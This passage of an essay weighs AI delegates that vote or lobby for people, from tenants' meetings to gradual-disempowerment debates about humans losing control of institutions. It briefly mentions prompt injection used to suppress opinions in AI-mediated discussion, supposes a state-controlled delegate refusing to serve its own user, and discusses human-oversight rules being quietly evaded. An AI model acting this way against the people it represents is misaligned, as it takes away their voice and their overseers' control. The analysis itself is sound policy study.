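The few who complained often wanted weaker claims. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a view that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. Habermolt tells its agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedges such as "however", which may have caused some of these complaints. It also tells them to admit when the profile gives no clear signal.

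Correcting an agent's memory changes only the opinions it gives later. Those it has already given elsewhere stay wrong until the user finds and edits each one, so the more opinions the agent has given, the more she has to correct.

### Can delegates make up for absent voters?

In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied groups that vote repeatedly. Under simple majority rule, the same minority can lose every time. Perpetual voting rules prevent this by giving more weight to people who have lost recently, but absences disrupt these rules.

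Under a rule called Perpetual Consensus, all forty households start with a weight of 1. If 24 households support the winning plan, each of them drops to about 0.33 (1 + 1 − 40/24) and every other household rises to 2. The rule treats an absent household as a loser, so it gains weight even if it would have liked the result. A household that starts at 1 and skips five meetings returns with a weight of 6.

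In the simulations, 20 voters, split into a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Each absent voter had a delegate that learned from the options the voter had approved before. Without delegates, absences generally made voters wait longer for a result they liked and, under most of the rules, made influence less equal. Delegates brought both measures close to their levels under full turnout, and fairness stayed roughly steady until voters missed more than half the rounds. Beyond that, the delegates had too few past votes to learn from.

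This is close to a best case for the delegates because they learned by assuming that voters weigh the features of each option in a fixed way, with some random noise, and the simulated voters behaved that way. Real residents change their minds and influence each other. Shah and colleagues also counted an outcome as faithful if it matched the result under either full or partial turnout, which is easier than matching full turnout alone.

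The simulations are right to compare delegates with absence, since many people would otherwise have no vote. If the tenant's delegate predicts her yes-or-no votes correctly 75% of the time, it gives her a net average of half a vote in the direction she wants (0.75 − 0.25), whereas absence gives her none.

She could instead give her vote to a neighbour, who could pass it on to someone else, a system called liquid democracy. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experimental evidence that this does worse than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. Participants struggled to judge potential delegates, and influence became concentrated. In Shah and colleagues' design, each AI delegate votes for only one person, so no voter collects other people's votes, though one company could still supply all the delegates.

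### Does a correct prediction carry a mandate?

Suppose a company uses the tenant's emails to build a model that correctly predicts all her votes. The model satisfies representational equivalence, but she never asked it to vote, and the other residents would be right to reject its ballot. Reisman (2025), in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, argues that democratic decisions are legitimate because of how people make them, and that AI "cannot bestow legitimacy". Low and Duys accept that learning someone's preferences is very different from having a mandate to act for them.

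However, the tenant can supply the mandate herself. Companies and residents' associations commonly let an absent member appoint a human proxy, and few people think this makes the vote invalid. If she deliberately appoints a delegate for this vote, and can both prove and withdraw the appointment, the objection is much weaker.

The objection is harder to answer for public elections, where secret ballots make it difficult to buy or punish a vote. A delegate has to store information about how its owner votes, and someone else might obtain it. Lavi replies that armies and banks already protect sensitive digital systems, and that people value political privacy less than they used to. But other people's willingness to post their politics online does not protect a voter whose landlord or employer wants to know how she voted.

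### Would people stop forming their own views?

AI Frontiers is broadly hopeful about proxies but warns that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate. The Habermas Machine experiments support this, since people's views shifted during deliberation. A delegate that has only the tenant's views from before the meeting may therefore wrongly predict how she would have voted after it.

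The delegate would have to predict how her neighbours' arguments would change her mind to be equivalent to her. Suppose it does so perfectly and votes yes. She comes home still opposed to the insulation, having heard none of the arguments, and learns that her own vote helped to raise her charges. The delegate voted as she would have voted after taking part, but she never went through the change of mind that would have made the result acceptable to her.

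AI delegates are also hard to reconcile with James Madison's view, cited in Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, that a legislature should "refine and enlarge the public views". Forty instructed delegates would mostly add up what the residents already think. If they acted as trustees and used their own judgment, they might refine those views, but no resident would have done the reasoning.

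Taking part through an AI mediator may not fully replace meeting in person either. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to each other. That can make people more candid, but they may not develop the trust and empathy that come from talking face to face. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* still argues for AI that helps citizens express and understand views rather than AI that speaks for them.

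Low and Duys reply that many people are already absent. A citizens' assembly has room for a few dozen people, and most decisions that affect someone are made without her. They want delegates for cases where bringing people together costs too much, not as replacements for people who already take part. This is a good answer in the case of the tenant, who has no time for the meeting and would not be arguing with her neighbours anyway.

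The case for delegates is weaker if the neighbours who already attend start sending them too. The residents' association could check for this by comparing attendance before and after it allows delegates. The building would lose little deliberation if thirty absent households gained a voice and the usual ten still came, but if those ten also stayed at home, no residents would be there to hear the arguments.

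### What if the delegates share a bias?

If delegates built on similar models are biased in the same direction, their errors don't cancel out. Suppose 24 households oppose the insulation and 16 support it. The table compares delegates that misjudge a quarter of the households on each side with delegates that misjudge only opponents.

| Delegates' errors | Correct votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 opponents and 4 supporters | 30 of 40 (75%) | Fails, 18–22 |
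| 6 opponents only | 34 of 40 (85%) | Passes, 22–18 |

The delegates that make fewer errors get the wrong result because all their errors favour insulation. A building that allows delegates should therefore check which way they err as well as how often.

Using several suppliers might not solve this. The agents that Habermolt's users ran outside the site presumably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike. Shared models also create a security risk, because an attack that works on one delegate may work on every delegate that uses the same model. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection in group discussions, where an attacker might use it to suppress an opinion.

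Human turnout is also biased, since people with less money often vote less. Delegates that lean one way could still make the count more representative if their bias is smaller than the bias caused by people not voting. The association could estimate both biases by asking a random sample of households how they would vote, then comparing the answers with the delegates' votes and with the votes of those who usually attend.

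It could also have each delegate show its principal the intended vote and the best argument against it before the deadline. Habermolt's users rarely corrected anything afterwards, so a prompt before the vote seems more promising, though some people would approve the vote without reading. If the tenant didn't answer, the delegate could abstain unless she had already given a clear instruction. She would then be absent again, but the count would record her absence rather than a guess at her vote.

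## Would a delegate for everyone keep people in control of institutions?

Forty households could meet and vote again if their delegates got the insulation vote wrong, but a country that has handed most of its work to AI may find it harder to change course. One concern, called the "intelligence curse", is that AI, like oil, gives governments an income that doesn't depend on their people. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (May 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that most of the concern would be resolved if everyone had a capable AI representative loyal to them before they lost their power.

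Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and calls its proposals quick guesses, but the argument is serious. People already have votes and property, but they often lack the time and knowledge to use them well. An AI adviser could invest a person's savings as skilfully as a company invests its own. It could also warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters of a government, while they could still act. She wouldn't need a job to keep her influence, because her adviser could copy whatever worked for everyone else.

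Greenblatt suggests requiring AI companies to let other firms retrain their models, so that loyal advisers get built. Many suppliers could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user, much as telecoms companies compete to sell service on a network that one of them owns. One reader objected that this wouldn't help if the AI companies kept their most advanced models to themselves. Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often, partly to narrow the gap between what they have internally and what the public can use.

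The property part of the argument depends on everyone earning similar returns. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one earns 5% a year while the other, which can afford better advisers, earns 7%. After 30 years, the slower group has more than four times its original wealth, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 36%. Someone with no savings has nothing for an adviser to invest, so her influence would depend mainly on her vote.

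### Two sides of a rent law

*Gradual Disempowerment*, whose first-named author is Jan Kulveit, recommended delegates. Kulveit (2025) still thinks they help at the margin, but argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they are not enough.

To judge his reasons, suppose parliament is considering a limit on rent rises that would save four million households £200 a year each. Twenty large companies own the homes and would each lose £40 million a year. Each side therefore has £800 million a year at stake.

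Kulveit starts from the premise that companies and states will have AI representatives too, which is hard to dispute. Anyone who expects only individuals to gain has to explain why organisations wouldn't use the same technology. The landlords' delegates would draft amendments and brief legislators, and the ministry would probably use AI to assess what they sent.

He also expects richer principals to buy more computation. Every citizen might have some minimum, but he expects a cheap model to lose to a corporate one with a large computing budget. The landlords' delegates could search thousands of wordings for an exemption, say for "refurbished" homes, that would defeat the law's purpose. The bargaining experiments support him, since people with weaker models got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. But scrutinising a bill differs from haggling because only one of the tenants' delegates has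 to spot the loophole, and it can then tell the others.

Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than most individuals can, and Kulveit argues that AI could increase their advantage. Companies and individuals currently both think with human brains. A company is limited by its best people's ideas and by how badly information travels between them, so a determined individual can sometimes outsmart it. AI could remove those limits for the company, while the tenant would still need time to read, decide and sleep. Kulveit would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you", though this is a guess about organisations nobody has built yet. The company's advantage would also be smaller while human legislators took weeks over each bill, and larger once the ministry's own work moved onto AI.

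Finally, a company's agents can coordinate better. Even if every AI were equally capable, the landlords' agents would share one aim and all their information. The tenants' delegates would serve four million different people, some of whom would rather see more homes built than rents limited.

Suppose £1 million of lobbying changes the chance of the law passing by one percentage point, and the law would last ten years.

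| Who pays | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One landlord company | £1 million | £4 million |
| One tenant, alone | £10 | 0.02p |
| Every tenant together | 25p each | £20 each |

A perfectly loyal delegate would correctly advise the tenant to keep her £10. But if all four million delegates gave the same advice, the tenants would lose a campaign worth eighty times its cost to them.

### Could delegates solve this themselves?

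One commenter on Kulveit's post replied that AI representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators, at least if they shared values. For the rent law, delegates could contact every household at almost no cost. They could arrange a pledge that took effect only if three million people signed, so nobody would risk paying for a campaign that never happened.

Each tenant would still have a reason to let others pay. If her delegate expected three million signatures without hers, she would save 25p by staying out. Most people might not care about 25p, but many would care about the risk of losing their home if they joined a rent strike. So delegates can make cooperation much easier when each person has little to lose, without doing the same when people have a lot to lose.

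Kulveit admits the outcome is unclear. He says it would be good to have a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcomes that agents can reach. His research group, ACS, tried to study this by having different AIs bargain and find compromises, but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of money. So his argument gives good reasons to doubt that delegates would be enough, but it doesn't show how large a difference in ability would make them inadequate.

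He concludes that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". But gradual disempowerment may take away such a state. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, because AI weakens the incentive to look after people while reformers are still at work. They want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. Greenblatt doubts that extra effort to spread such technology would achieve much, since firms already have huge incentives to make people who work with AI more productive.

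Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems are aligned, the heads of governments and AI companies will have truthful advisers and are unlikely to let themselves lose control. The more likely result, it argues, is that a few people hold most of the power. The post's rough guess is that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The difference may be small for the tenant, because parliament could ignore her either way. But it affects the remedy, because a ruling group could choose to share its power or fight to keep it.

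The same post suggests that many problems of overseeing the state could be fixed if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests, and that a gradual process would leave time to respond. A reader of Greenblatt's post disputes the timing, arguing that while AI is weak enough for the user's skill to matter, ministries and corporate legal teams will use it better than ordinary people, who may already have lost by the time skill stops mattering. This objection probably underrates modest help. An adviser that can explain the "refurbished" exemption in two sentences is useful long before it can replace a lawyer, as long as legislators still need the tenants' votes.

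### Unequal access

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they can use one, how good it is, and how many they can run. Quantity can partly make up for quality, because several limited agents may do better than one advanced agent if they approach a task differently. Near-identical copies add much less. People with few alternatives may also depend on their agents more, so a fault or interruption hurts them most.

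The number of submissions could matter a lot in the consultation on the rent law. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring agents to disclose whom they represent. The ministry could then count people instead of messages, so 100,000 submissions from one landlord would count once. Disclosure wouldn't affect work done out of sight, such as searching for loopholes. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) treats thousands of agents negotiating or lobbying for one firm as an increase in institutional power, not just productivity, and says governance should constrain it. The paper also calls for a "refusal floor", so that people who decline to use such systems don't lose access to work, care or public services.

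Agents could also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues point to agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out. They note that in some studies, AI tools helped less experienced workers most, but it is far from clear that the same would be true of agents that do the whole job.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than the inequalities people already live with. That is the right comparison for the rent law, because landlords can already afford lobbyists and most tenants can't. If a basic delegate helps a tenant with no adviser more than an excellent one helps a company with a good legal team, the gap between them could narrow even though the company has the better AI.

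### Do oversight rules survive competition?

If delegates can't keep institutions under control, the law could still require people to make or approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard such requirements as stopgaps. Faster AI can make evading them more profitable. Suppose human review costs a lender £2 million a year and inspectors would catch a breach one year in five. The fine has to exceed £10 million to make evasion unprofitable. If AI gets faster and waiting for human review comes to cost the lender £10 million a year, the fine has to exceed £50 million.

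David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, is more pessimistic. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that politicians would keep promising human oversight and voters would keep supporting it, but competition would stop governments from putting it into practice.

Some rules last even though they cost firms money. Limits on lorry drivers' hours reduce what a haulage firm can earn, but its rivals face the same limits and a device in the cab records the hours driven. Human review is harder to enforce because an inspector can check that someone signed a decision, but not whether they thought about it first. Competition may therefore lead organisations to stop reviewing decisions properly while the rule requiring review stays in place. The EU's delay to its oversight duties is weak evidence either way, since the main reason given was late preparation.

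*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) estimates how long safeguards could delay the loss of human control over institutions. In its model, people's capacity to run institutions declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions and high-impact issues are guaranteed attention. These estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how quickly people lose that capacity, and nobody has observed the process it describes. A delay of ten years or more could still be valuable if people used it to build something that lasted.

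International agreements could remove some of the pressure. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is hopeful because few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both require human review and 1 if neither does. If only one drops the requirement, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each threatens to drop the rule for good if the other does. With next year's gains worth $\delta$ times this year's, keeping the rule pays if

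$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 0.5.$$

If cheating stays hidden for one extra year, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.71. Agreements therefore need good inspection, and AI might help with that. But if a short lead in AI gave one country a permanent advantage, the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter cheating. Duvenaud compares the problem to world wars, which people could see coming and still failed to prevent.

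### A delegate from the state

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to an AI agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones. They leave open whether governments should run a public agent or subsidise private ones. They also warn that a single provider could lock people in, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services.

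*Private Again* (2026) argues for public access to agents that protect people's privacy and so make it harder to discriminate against them. It compares this to free internet in public libraries and to *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 American case that established a right to a lawyer for criminal defendants who can't afford one. The legal comparison is relevant to delegates in general because it shows that a state can pay someone to oppose it.

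One commenter on Kulveit's post goes further and suggests that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI that reflects their values. These AIs would debate in a giant parliament under fixed rules. This would deal with unequal spending and provide a way to coordinate. But the commenter thinks it would also require a ban on competing private AIs, and that rich principals would have a strong incentive to evade it.

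It would also give the government control of every delegate. A reader of Greenblatt's post warns that a government could insist that delegates put obeying its laws first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the laws. Duvenaud expects states to keep the most capable AI for themselves and deny citizens anything that could organise effective protest. If the ministry sided with the landlords, the tenant's public delegate might refuse to help with a rent strike. Another reader replies that the powerful are not a single group, and that some factions would defend such a system while others tried to corrupt it.

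Giving people vouchers to spend with any approved supplier would avoid reliance on a single provider, especially if combined with Greenblatt's rule on retraining. But the state would still set the vouchers' value and approve the suppliers, so it would be better to have an independent body do both.

### One delegate for many people

The tenants could also pool their money. Sharp and colleagues think that broad access to agents could help grassroots groups draft policy proposals and run campaigns. Kulveit also wants developers to prioritize AI that helps people coordinate. If each of the four million households paid £1 to a tenants' union, the union would have £4 million for a delegate that could study every amendment and pursue one agreed set of aims. A shared delegate would address the problems of computation and coordination more directly than four million separate ones.

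A union's delegate may not serve all the union's members, because it takes instructions from whoever runs the union. Members who prefer more building to a limit on rents may find that their subscriptions pay for arguments in favour of the limit. The union could use members' personal delegates to survey their views, then have the members themselves vote on the main choice. It would also have to stop its officials from secretly changing the delegate's instructions afterwards.

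Members of a tenants' union can also withhold their rent, which gives them power even if the landlord has the better AI. This could still hurt landlords when nobody needs the tenants' labour, but only if the tenants pay the rent themselves. A government that supports people without jobs would therefore leave them more leverage by paying them directly than by paying their landlords.
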